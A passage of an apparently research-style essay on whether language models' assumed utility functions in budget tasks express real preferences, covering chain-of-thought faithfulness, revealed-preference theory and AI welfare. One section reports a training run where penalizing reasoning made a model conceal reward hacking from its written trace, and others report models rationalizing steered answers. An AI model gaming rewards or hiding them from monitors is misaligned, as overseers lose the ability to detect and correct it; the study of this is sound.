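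In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five small models that were not trained for reasoning. They used simple classifiers, called probes, to predict each model's final answer from its internal activity just before it began to reason. On three of the four tasks, the predictions were mostly very accurate. They were less accurate on logical deduction, where reasoning improved the models' accuracy most. This suggests that the models worked out more of those answers while writing their reasoning.

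The researchers then pushed the internal activity toward the opposite answer. This often changed the model's answer, and the model sometimes invented a fact to support the change, in one case that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A reasoning model they tested changed its answers much less often. But Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) got stronger results in *Therefore I am. I Think*, with reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a software tool. Similar interventions reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the models often rationalized the new decision in their traces.

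A successful prediction does not prove that the model has already decided, because a probe may detect the option that the model is about to name next instead of its final answer (*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, 2026). In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) also found that models trained on the output of reasoning models frequently changed their initial answers as they reasoned.

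Most of these tasks have only a few possible answers, but a budget round has at least 101, even if points can't be split. A model could lean toward "mostly A" before writing the trace and still need the trace to arrive at 67 points.

### Changing the text without changing the behavior

Training can also make what a model writes differ from what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means finding a way to score well without doing the task as intended.

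Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This was a small run and not part of any released model, but the comparison is good evidence that the penalty changed the text.

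If a developer penalized formulas in answers to personal questions, a model might learn to write about balance and peace of mind while its allocations still followed log utility. A trace without a formula would then be weak evidence that the model had not used one.

Researchers often can't see the trace, because many providers show only a summary. The visible answer is a poor substitute. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its trace in 55.4% of these cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A summary could also omit the one line in which a model assumes a utility function.

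### Comparing the allocation with the stated utility

Budget tasks have an advantage over most tests of faithfulness because a stated utility function implies an exact allocation. A researcher can solve for that allocation and compare it with the model's answer.

Suppose two models both write that they will maximize −1/a − 1/b, the utility function with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, where a and b are the dollars they receive if Asset A or Asset B pays out. If the assets' prices are p_A and p_B, one more point spent on A adds 1/(a²·p_A) to utility, and one more point spent on B adds 1/(b²·p_B). Utility is highest when these amounts are equal, so each model should divide its points in proportion to the square roots of the two prices. At prices of 1 and 4, the ratio is 1 to 2.

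| Prices of A and B | Points on A implied by the stated utility | Model X's answer | Model Y's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 33.3 | 33 | 50 |
| 1 and 9 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 and 1 | 66.7 | 67 | 50 |

Both models have a consistency score of 1, but only Model X's choices match the utility function it stated. Model Y chooses as if it had log utility.

The stated utility function also shows how much the mismatch matters. At prices of 1 and 9, the allocation it implies pays 25 dollars or 8.33 dollars with equal probability, which is equivalent under that function to a sure 12.50 dollars. Model Y's even split pays 50 dollars or 5.56 dollars, equivalent to a sure 10 dollars, so Model Y gives up 20% of the value it could have had by its own stated standard.

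A match between the stated utility function and the allocation in a single round is weak evidence that the function produced the choice, because some Cobb-Douglas function fits any split that puts points on both assets. For example, if a model is already going to put 70 points on A, it can write down 0.7 ln a + 0.3 ln b, which implies exactly 70 points at any prices. Researchers should therefore check whether the function from one round predicts the allocations in later rounds.

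Some mismatches come from bad arithmetic, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that the model ignored its stated utility. Suppose a model states −1/a − 1/b but forgets the square roots and divides its points in proportion to the prices themselves. At prices of 1 and 4, it puts 20 points on A instead of 33.3. The allocation is wrong for the stated utility but follows from the faulty derivation, which suggests that the model used what it wrote, since the two would be unlikely to match by coincidence. A coder should record both the allocation that the function implies and the one that the written steps imply.

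### Fitting a utility to the choices

Researchers can also estimate a utility function from the choices and compare it with the stated one. Fitting the CES family to the table would give a ρ of about −1 for Model X and exactly 0 for Model Y. The model that omitted the square roots would appear to have Leontief utility, because spending in proportion to prices buys equal amounts of both goods.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, made this kind of comparison for medical decisions. Models read about a patient and diagnosed a condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers separately asked the models for the probability p that the patient had the condition. If a false alarm costs c_FP and a missed illness costs c_FN, the expected cost of diagnosing the condition is (1 − p)·c_FP and the expected cost of ruling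 it out is p·c_FN. Deferring has a fixed cost. They estimated the relative costs that best explained each model's decisions, allowing for some randomness.

The models were also asked how heavily they would weigh each kind of error. Their answers can differ from the weights their decisions imply. Suppose a model's stated weights make a missed illness 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If deferring is not an option, it should diagnose the illness whenever the probability of illness is above 5%. If it does so only above 20%, its decisions imply a ratio of 4.

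The table shows how often the models' decisions matched the best decision under each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions, but a match of 24.2% is still very low with only three options. The models generally exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general did not reliably help.

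These results come from self-reports, not traces. Yamin and colleagues asked for the costs in separate prompts that did not call for a diagnosis, so a model could have reasoned with one set of costs when deciding and made up another when asked. For a budget task, a better comparison would use the utility function the model writes while making the allocation.

Fitted preferences can also change with the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own probability estimate to the decision prompt, the models deferred less, and the implied costs changed substantially. GPT-5 with high reasoning then matched its newly fitted costs in every case. A researcher who takes the stated utility from one prompt and the choices from another may therefore find a mismatch caused by the difference in prompts. Giving the models explicit costs was only partly successful. With high reasoning, GPT-5's implied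 costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings.

Researchers need to know that a fitted utility function fits well before they compare it with a stated one. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) had six small models choose between pairs of lotteries and fitted many families of utility functions, including linear, constant relative risk aversion and prospect theory. They then tested how well the best one predicted new choices. Accuracy was 93.88% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but 60.12% for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

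This seems to contradict the near-perfect fits that Ge and colleagues found for reasoning models. The choice of lotteries may explain part of the difference. Some of the pairs that Wang, Li and Chen used had equal expected values, so a model that maximized expected value could have picked either lottery and might have looked erratic. The best fit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was Epstein-Zin utility, an elaborate function from financial economics that the model probably does not compute.

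### Replacing or removing the reasoning

Comparing a model's stated utility function with its choices can reveal a mismatch, but a match doesn't show whether writing the function down affected the choices. To test that, researchers have to edit the reasoning trace and see whether the choices change.

Researchers can test this by replacing the formula in a trace. Suppose a model has written that it will use log utility, with prices of 1 for A and 4 for B. A researcher changes the formula to −1/a − 1/b, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the allocation to A moves from 50 points to about 33, the written formula can control the choice. The researcher should also restart the trace from the same place several times with the original formula, to see how much the allocation varies without the change.

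Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, showed that inserted reasoning can have large effects on how models answer questions without a single right answer. They asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item, such as Einstein, that the models normally included more than 99% of the time. When the researchers inserted a plausible reason for leaving that item out, the models included it 7% to 44% of the time.

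A budget task also has no right answer, so a model has less reason to reject a new formula than to correct an altered sum. Asking the model afterward why it chose its allocation would be much less informative. When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, Qwen3-8B cited the inserted plausible reason 14% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and Qwen3-235B 71%. Otherwise, the models typically gave unrelated explanations.

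The other intervention removes the reasoning and checks whether the choices stay the same. Cox and colleagues replaced traces with an ellipsis and found that in 18 of 20 model-task combinations, the answer changed at most 20% of the time. Answers changed more often when they substituted a misleading trace. On an anachronism-spotting task, every model changed more than half of its answers, even though reasoning improved accuracy little on that task. Since these models followed misleading traces when they did not need a trace to answer, a model that follows a substituted formula may not have needed its original formula.

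Using both interventions in the same rounds gives a clearer picture.

| | Allocation changes when the reasoning is removed | Allocation stays the same when the reasoning is removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Allocation follows the new formula** | The written formula probably produced the choice | The model had the answer already but defers to a formula in its trace |
| **Allocation ignores the new formula** | Another part of the trace probably matters | The text made little difference, though the model may do the same calculation internally |

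The test works best at prices where the stated formula gives a different answer from the model's default. If a model splits its points evenly whenever it can't reason, removing a trace about log utility will change nothing, because log utility also gives an even split. A trace with −1/a − 1/b at prices of 1 and 9 is more informative. If the model was using that formula, removing the trace should move its allocation from 25 points on A to 50.

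Both interventions require reading and editing the full trace, so Hao and colleagues left out closed models. Researchers can still fit a utility function to a closed model's choices and compare it with any function that appears in the answer or the summary.

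## Whether a self-imposed utility is a preference

Suppose a model has 100 points to divide between two assets, where a dollar from Asset A costs 1 point and a dollar from Asset B costs 2. It writes that the problem gives no utility function, assumes log utility, derives an even split and puts 50 points on each asset. Even if the trace is faithful and this derivation produced the answer, it is unclear whether the model prefers the allocation, because a student could write the same lines in an exam without wanting the money. The question is hard partly because economists and philosophers disagree about what a preference is.

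### Preference as consistent choice

On a common reading, Samuelson tried in 1938 to explain consumer demand from choices alone. Guala, in *Preferences*, quotes his aim of "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Some economists took this to mean that preferences are just patterns of choice. Others hold the weaker view that choices are evidence for preferences but distinct from them.

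Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend a strict version of the choice-based approach. They write that "the testable implications of a theory are its content", which makes any other evidence that inspired the theory irrelevant. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in Gul and Pesendorfer's essay: only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, theories that predict the same choices are equivalent, and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of some function.

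By this standard, a model that derives an even split from log utility has the same preferences as one that splits evenly out of habit, as long as their choices never differ. The word "assume" in the trace makes no difference. The trace could still help researchers predict new choices. If the chance that A pays out rises from 50% to 70%, a model that maximizes expected log utility will spend 70 points on A, while one that splits evenly out of habit will still spend 50. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept those choices as evidence, but not the trace that led a researcher to test for them.

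Dietrich and List object that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots they dig up to develop theories about how people lived. The blog Noahpinion, in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), gives an example from finance. Stock prices alone cannot show whether prices moved because investors became more cautious or because their expectations changed, but a survey of investors might.

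Guala describes a similar problem with two people who go to the same pizzeria. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers another one but believes it is closed. They make the same choice despite having different preferences, so an observer needs to know what they believe to infer what they prefer.

What a model's allocation shows also depends on what the model believes about its task. If it treats the budget task as an exercise, its allocation shows what it thinks the correct solution is, but the same allocation could show what it wants if it believes the payoffs are real and its own. Interpreting the choice therefore requires reading the trace, which may contain evidence of how the model understood the task.

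### Preference as a comparative evaluation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, in which someone rates one thing above another. The philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that the preferences economists use are *total* evaluations, which cover everything the chooser considers relevant except beliefs about the facts and limits on what is available. A total evaluation can rest on a whim and doesn't have to be careful, well informed or selfish. The economist Amartya Sen warned against confusing what people choose with what makes them better off, and Hausman thinks preferences are distinct from both.

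Under this definition, assuming a utility function is different from having the preferences it describes. A mathematician may assume a statement they believe is false in order to derive a contradiction. A model can likewise assume a ranking of payoffs without ranking them that way itself. A trace containing "an even chance of nothing is too risky, and log utility reflects that" would be better evidence that the model had evaluated the outcome, because the judgment comes before the formula.

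The log formula also leaves out things that a total evaluation would include, such as the chooser's other money. Suppose the chooser already has w dollars and has log utility over total wealth. At the prices above, the best bundle is (100 + w)/2 dollars from A and (100 − w)/4 dollars from B, as long as w is no more than 100. The model's even split, which gives 50 dollars from A and 25 from B, is therefore correct only if the chooser has no other money. A chooser who already has 100 dollars or more should put every point on A.

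Another problem with log utility over the payoff alone is that it ranks an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing below a sure cent, because the logarithm falls without limit as the payoff approaches zero. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 was close to risk neutral about a gamble on 20 tokens or nothing. A model with that attitude could not be using log utility as its general ranking of payoffs, even if it assumed log utility in a budget task. People also tend to ignore their other wealth when the stakes are small, so leaving it out does not distinguish models from people. But both problems suggest that the formula is a convenience for one kind of exercise.

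In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) distinguish *behavioral preferences*, a ranking that fits someone's choices, from *mental preferences*, the person's actual attitudes. They see no reason to assume, as standard economics does, that the two are the same. They point out that if we treated a person as a robot that receives a choice problem and outputs an option, consistency would have no mental meaning. A high consistency score is therefore evidence only of behavioral preferences.

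*What Preferences Really Are* (2018) argues that preferences in economics need no explicit definition like Hausman's. If so, economics may not be able to settle whether an assumed formula is "really" a preference. The answer could depend on the purpose, since a description good enough for predicting a model's allocations may be useless for judging what is good for the model.

### Preference as a disposition

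Guala argues that preferences are dispositions to choose, rather than behavior or specifically mental states. These dispositions depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different choosers. A committee, for example, can have preferences that no individual's psychology explains. On this account, a preference can work through written algebra as well as through a feeling.

Dietrich and List, by contrast, consider preferences real mental states, as real as the electrons that physicists infer from indirect evidence. They identify preferences largely by their role in motivating action. Preferences need not be described in terms of brain processes, so this view allows for preferences in software. But a formula that a model uses to calculate an answer does not necessarily motivate the model. The request to solve the problem may motivate it instead.

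The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a reliable way to predict its behavior, and he applied this to chess computers. When a model writes "assume log utility", one could attribute to it a desire for money with diminishing returns or a desire to answer the question well. Both predict the even split, but the second also predicts that the model will use linear utility when told to and write a poem when asked for one. The second is the better interpretation because it explains far more of what the model does.

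*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines models' preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks, which avoids the question of whether models are conscious. In the study, 20 models chose between tasks and then started on the task they chose. In one experiment, they chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Models were generally more likely to choose the shorter version when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors.

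Even a hundred traces that use log utility would not show what the model is disposed to do. It might tend to balance its payoffs, or it might tend to assume log utility when an economics exercise doesn't specify a utility function. Both tendencies produce the same allocations in a budget task, but only the tendency to balance payoffs is a preference about money.

### Preferences formed while answering

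A model could have a preference even if it had no utility function before it was asked. People often don't have a ready-made preference either. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people construct many of their preferences while answering a question. In experiments he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein in the early 1970s, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a modest prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet asked for a higher price to give up the second bet. A fixed ranking of the two bets can't explain both answers.

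A model could therefore form a preference while writing its trace, but only by drawing on some attitude toward the payoffs. Someone with no prior opinion about two assets might imagine ending up with 25 dollars or with nothing, and find the second outcome too disappointing. A model that reaches an even split because economics problems usually come with a utility function has constructed an answer without drawing on any such attitude.

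Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, would be less sure of this contrast. They propose that people make decisions much as language models produce text, by predicting what comes next from the situation, their memories and their sense of who they are. People who think of themselves as rock fans, for example, are drawing a conclusion from past experience, under the influence of their social groups, rather than reading off a stored utility function. In this theory, preferences result from the process that produces behavior and do not have to exist before it starts.

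### Maximizing as a learned norm

Leibo and colleagues compare two ways of making a decision. In the first, familiar from economics, a person lists the options, works out the consequences of each and picks the one with the highest expected value. In the second, the person asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what a person like that does in this kind of situation.

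The researchers argue that people learn the economist's procedure as a norm for situations where others expect it. Journals reject economics papers that violate the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who cannot produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. Someone can follow the procedure without any built-in drive to maximize utility. A stated goal such as maximizing quarterly profits is part of the context and makes some continuations more likely than others.

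Leibo and colleagues take their example of skill without maximization from the Hadza, a people in Tanzania who hunt with bows. A study they cite found that expert bow makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and that most participants justified their choices with comments such as "it is the Hadza way". An observer could still describe an expert bow maker as solving an optimization problem.

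This is a plausible explanation for the log-utility trace. The model recognizes an economics problem and does what a competent solver would do, which is to write down a utility function and a budget constraint and then solve for the best bundle. Training that rewards correct answers could strengthen this habit, much as journal rejections do for economists. The model would then be following a norm about how to answer, without having a utility function of its own.

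The theory is about people, however, and its main support is Leibo and colleagues' argument that it can explain, with fewer assumptions, whatever utility-based theories explain. It is also hard to refute, because it can attribute any change in behavior to a change in context. The theory shows how a model could maximize without an inner utility, but not that any particular model lacks one.

If people's preferences also come from learned patterns, we can't deny that a model has a preference just because it learned its utility formula from textbooks.

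### The exercise argument

The suspicion that the model is only solving an exercise can take the form of an argument:

1. The prompt gives no objective.
2. The model supplies a utility function because the task resembles a problem with an answer.
3. The model would have supplied a different function if the task had differed in a way that matters to no one.
4. A preference does not depend on changes that matter to no one.
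5. So the allocation expresses no preference about the payoffs.

Chen and colleagues asked for the solutions "that you like most", so one could object that the prompt does give an objective. A host who asks a guest which cake she likes most wants to know her tastes, not what she would choose if she assumed a utility function and maximized it. The prompt does set an aim, but it leaves the model to say what it likes.

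This objection is right about the prompt, but it weakens the case that the model expressed a preference. A model that notes the lack of a utility function has replaced a question about its preferences with a problem that has a solution. The prompt may have encouraged this by using the word "solutions". The prompt also cast the model as "a human decision maker", so the model could have taken "you" to mean an imaginary person and used log utility as a guess about that person's tastes.

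Other prompts state an objective, such as the instruction to "maximize your payoff" that Wang, Yao and colleagues used in 2025. The exercise argument does not apply to these prompts, but an allocation that follows an instruction is no better evidence of a preference.

### Whether picking a formula reveals a preference

Another objection is that the model had several formulas to choose from, each implying an attitude to risk, so picking log utility seems to reveal a preference for caution.

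But what we can infer from a choice depends on what the chooser was comparing. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who receives the files of two job candidates in a pile and picks candidate A because that file is on top, ignoring the contents. An observer wrongly concludes that this person thinks A is the better candidate. Similarly, a model that uses log utility because it is the most familiar formula has compared formulas, and the cautious allocation is a side effect.

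Familiarity and convenience won't explain every case. Linear utility is just as standard as log utility and even easier to solve, so a model that chooses log utility instead may have a reason. If the model writes that putting everything on A could leave it with nothing, and picks log utility to avoid that, it has evaluated the outcomes. Claude Opus 5 did something similar in the pension scenario described earlier, when it chose a high risk-aversion coefficient because a shortfall would do more harm than a surplus would do good.

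In such a case, the model did not supply the function only because the task resembled a problem with an answer. The exercise argument is strongest against traces that introduce a formula without a reason, or for a reason unrelated to the payoffs. It is much weaker when a judgment about the payoffs determines which formula the model uses, even if the rest of the trace is algebra. Counting every mention of log utility as an exercise would obscure this difference.

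### Changes that matter to no one

Some models are probably more likely than others to supply a different function after a trivial change. In the token gambles that Mikaelson and colleagues studied, rewording the prompt noticeably changed Opus 5's choices but had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's. How often rewording a budget task changes the formula in the trace is unknown.

The phrase "matters to no one" is also unclear. The person who always takes the top file cares about the order of the pile, even if nobody else does, and a model that reliably favors the first option might count as caring about order too. A more precise premise would cover only changes that leave every payoff and probability the same. A preference about payoffs should stay the same under those changes, although the model might also have a preference about something else, such as position.

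The claim about trivial changes would not apply to a model that always used log utility. But stability is not enough for a preference, since a spreadsheet with a log-utility formula is also stable. Someone who doubts that the model has expressed a preference can therefore drop that claim and argue only that assuming a function to complete an exercise is not the same as evaluating the payoffs. This argument applies equally to stable and unstable models.

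The premise that preferences don't depend on trivial changes has a different problem, because people's choices often depend on such changes. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, for instance, rewording the prices made people less consistent too. If any sensitivity to wording ruled out a preference, people would have far fewer preferences than we normally think.

A common reply is that people have underlying true preferences that the wording distorts. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticizes economists' attempts to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. These attempts implicitly treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and there is little reason to believe such an agent exists. Saying that people have hidden true preferences while models have none would be just as questionable.

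A more reasonable view is that the dependence is a matter of degree. The more often trivial changes lead a model to supply a different function, the weaker the evidence that any of those functions describes what it prefers. This view applies to both people and models, but it no longer justifies concluding outright that the allocation expresses no preference.

The allocation also need not depend on the assumed utility function. A model might assume log utility under one wording and split evenly "to diversify" under another, allocating 50 points both times. And an allocation that reflects no preference about money may still reflect a preference for giving a competent answer. At most, the argument shows that the formula is poor evidence of what the model prefers among the payoffs.

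### A student, an investor, an adviser and a calculator

Suppose an exam question gives prices and a budget but omits the utility function. A student writes "assume log utility" and solves for an even split. We would conclude that she wants to pass the exam, but not that she likes balanced portfolios. If she then won 100 points to invest for herself, she might put them all on A without contradicting her exam answer.

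An investor reads about the same rule in a textbook and decides to keep half of her savings in each of two funds. Once a year, she moves money between them to restore the even split. It is reasonable to say that she prefers this way of investing, even though she borrowed the rule just as the student did and may never think about utility when she applies it. She adopted it for its results, has to live with them, and can give it up if they are worse than she expected.

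This answers the objection that people follow rules too. A rule can express a preference even if the person following it did not invent it and no longer thinks about the reasons for it. But the investor's rule is connected to what she wants from her savings, and the words "assume log utility" do not establish a similar connection for a model.

A financial adviser whose client hasn't said how much risk is acceptable might assume a typical level of caution and recommend an even split. This assumption is a guess about the client, and it is wrong if the client is bolder or more timid. The adviser may invest their own savings quite differently. Similarly, when a model makes an allocation for a user or plays a human decision maker, its assumed utility function may be a guess about that person.

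A calculator with the log-utility rule built in takes two prices and returns an even split. It scores a perfect 1 on any set of prices. Under a strict choice-based theory, there is no obvious way to deny that the calculator has preferences, which is a good reason to think that "preference" has a very thin meaning in such a theory. A language model, unlike the calculator, can select a formula, but this matters only if the selection responds to something about the outcomes, since adding a random selector to the calculator would not give it preferences.

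One way to compare these cases is by what would make each formula a mistake. The student's is a mistake if the examiner wanted a different one, the adviser's if it doesn't fit the client, and the investor's if it doesn't suit her own goals. The calculator's can be wrong only if it differs from what its designer intended. If a user tells a model "I'm more cautious than that" and it simply switches to a higher risk-aversion coefficient, it is acting like the adviser. Its formula would be its own preference only if the formula could be wrong about the model's goals, and a trace containing the word "assume" doesn't show what those goals would be.

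### What a preference-based theory of welfare would need

The question matters in practice because, according to some theories, a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it prefers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues cite several works in which preferences are a possible basis for claims about AI welfare, though they take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status. If a self-imposed utility function were a preference in the relevant sense, one might think an economist could infer a model's welfare from its allocations.

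Welfare economists do something like this for people. Thoma (2020) explains that the orthodox approach represents people's interests by a preference relation derived from their observed choices. It aims to avoid paternalism by judging a policy according to how the people it affects see their own interests. But this aim does not settle which of a person's attitudes count as their interests.

Gul and Pesendorfer defend the orthodox approach because it takes preferences as given, and they call the welfare analysis of neuroeconomists, who study the brain processes behind decisions, "a form of social activism". Noahpinion replies that choosing any measure of welfare, including one based on choices, is a value judgment. This reply is especially relevant to language models, because there is no established practice of treating their choices as a guide to their interests.

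Even people's consistent choices can be a terrible guide to what they want. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone whose choices consistently minimize their own happiness, perhaps because they follow a rule of thumb unrelated to what they want. A ranking fits these choices perfectly, but it is the reverse of the person's real preferences, so it would be absurd to use it to measure their well-being. A formula that a model picked up from textbooks could be just as unrelated to the model's welfare, if it has any.

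A preference-based theory applies only if there is a subject for whom things can go better or worse. Philosophers disagree about whether this requires consciousness, and a budget task provides no evidence either way. The preference would also have to belong to that subject. If a model assumes a log-utility function on behalf of a user, or while playing a human, the function would at most describe the interests of the user or the character.

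The theory would also need an outcome that the subject can get or fail to get. In budget tasks, models allocate imaginary dollars and receive none. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if log utility over payoffs measured a model's welfare, every model would end up infinitely badly off however it divided the budget. If the model assumed linear utility instead, its welfare would be zero. Only the assumed utility function would have changed, not the model's situation, which is strong evidence that the function does not measure welfare.

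The budget task may also miss what a model does care about. Rubinstein and Salant note that some preferences never show up in a person's choices because the person doesn't control the outcomes. In a game where both players do best by coordinating on one of two actions, a player may strongly prefer one of the coordinated outcomes but can't choose between them alone. Similarly, a model in a budget experiment decides how to divide its budget but usually not whether to do the task. If the aversion to tedious work that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues measured is a preference that matters for welfare, a model could have a stake in whether it must work through 25 rounds of arithmetic but not in how it divides the budget.

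## Tests that could separate a preference from a solved exercise

If a model is only solving an exercise, its answer should depend on the numbers in the prompt, not on what they stand for. If it has a preference about the payoffs, its choices should depend on what the payoffs are, stay the same when the question is asked differently, and affect what the model does next. Researchers have tried all of these tests on language models, mostly with tasks other than budget allocation.

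### Changing the goods and who receives them

Mikaelson and colleagues gave nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even gamble worth 10 tokens on average. At first the tokens had no use, and only the recipient varied: the model itself, a human user or another AI. The researchers then gave the tokens a use. For an AI, more tokens meant either more GPU cores (the processors that AI models run on) or stronger steering of its future responses toward helpful and aligned behavior. For a person, each token was worth 10 dollars.

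A model that maximizes the expected number of tokens should switch from the gamble to the sure amount at about the same point in every version. A model with preferences about the outcomes would probably switch at different points, since an extra GPU core is unlikely to lose value at exactly the same rate as an extra dollar. The table gives the certainty equivalents of three models. The last three rows are the figures for tokens with no use plus the shifts the researchers report.

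| Certainty equivalent in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For itself | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.60 |
| For a person | 9.50 | 7.98 | 7.76 |
| For another AI | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.18 |
| For itself, tokens bring GPU cores | 9.50 | 8.59 | 9.31 |
| For itself, tokens bring steering | 9.50 | 8.04 | 8.87 |
| For a person, tokens bring money | 9.50 | 7.88 | 8.15 |

An answer of 9.50 means risk neutrality, as in the earlier token gambles. GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers, as one would expect from a solved exercise. The prompts did not specify how many GPU cores a token would bring, so the model had little information besides the number of tokens.

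The shifts in the other two models are harder to interpret because, like the financial adviser in the earlier example, a model could produce them without any preference about the goods. When the tokens were for a person, the prompt included an instruction to estimate what that person would want. People tend to avoid risk, and often avoid it more when they decide for someone else. A certainty equivalent of 7.98 may therefore reflect a forecast of the user's taste for risk, or a rule about being careful with other people's property.

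A similar rule could explain much of what Opus 5 did when the tokens were for an AI. With GPU cores at stake, its certainty equivalent was about 8.59 both for itself and for another AI. With steering, it was about 8.04 for itself and 8.30 for another AI. This looks more like "take fewer chances when the outcome has real effects" than like self-interest. Opus 5 was more cautious with steering than with GPU cores, but a rule could also explain that difference if it called for extra care with anything that changes how an AI behaves.

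The method could also miss a dislike of one of the goods. A model with a preference against being steered might try to get fewer tokens, and so choose the sure amount less often as that amount grew. The researchers excluded results that did not show a steady move toward the sure amount. Qwen3-8B's steering results failed this check, although the cause may be noise in such a small model.

GPT-5.6 Sol became more cautious with larger sums when offered a gamble that paid either 50% more or 50% less than its average. The model was risk-neutral when the average was $10, but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the risk when the average was $10 million. For Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share given up rose from about 5% to about 15%. People also become more cautious as stakes rise, so the models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data.

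Expected value maximization cannot explain this change, but log utility over total wealth can explain GPT-5.6 Sol's figures at the two ends of the range. Someone with that utility function and about 6 million dollars in existing wealth would be almost neutral about the small gamble and would give up 8% on the large one. Because log utility is also a textbook formula, sensitivity to stakes is weak evidence that a model has stopped solving an exercise.

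Claude Opus 5.5 refused every request to choose tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no use. These refusals may not show a strong preference against such choices, because the order of the options also affected how often it refused. In the scenario about AI autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when the sure option came first. The researchers suspect that the wording triggered the refusals.

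### Asking the same question in a different form

Cook and colleagues tested whether models still appear fair when the setting changes. They used the dictator game, in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If Player B refuses, Player A keeps everything, so a Player A who cares only about money should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half. Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

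The researchers then described a game with the same payoffs as a currency trade. A trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount on a position worth 100,000 dollars. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price, so the trader does best by offering no discount. In this version, the models moved toward maximizing their own payoff, and both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero.

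If the models were solving an exercise, their answers would depend on which known problem the prompt resembled. Their written reasons suggest that this happened. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That reason makes sense in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but is irrelevant in a game where Player A loses nothing if the offer is refused. Cook and colleagues concluded from the reasoning traces that the currency version works at least partly by steering models away from the academic literature on these games.

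The model's role also affected the size of the offer. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1% of the pot when it advised Player A, but offered about 46% when it played the game itself.

These results count against a general preference for equal payoffs, but not against every preference for fairness. A person who would split a windfall with a stranger might see no reason to give a bank a discount. Ownership also differs, since the trader already owns the position and nobody has earned the pot. A cleaner test would keep the two parties and the ownership the same and change only the words that identify the game.

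People are also sensitive to wording, so a model can fail a reframing test by responding as a person would. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical matter. Describing it as a special treat rather than a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%.

Researchers can also change the question by asking for a price instead of a choice. Suppose one gamble gives an 80% chance of $10 and another gives a 20% chance of $40. A chooser with a single ranking should put the higher price on whichever gamble it would choose, and so should a model that applies one formula to both questions. As described earlier, many people choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

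Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 did the same in a preregistered experiment with 28 pairs of gambles. Each choice and each price came from a separate conversation. If q is the share of choices that favor the safer gamble, and r is the chance that the model prices the safer gamble higher, the rate of disagreement is

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r.

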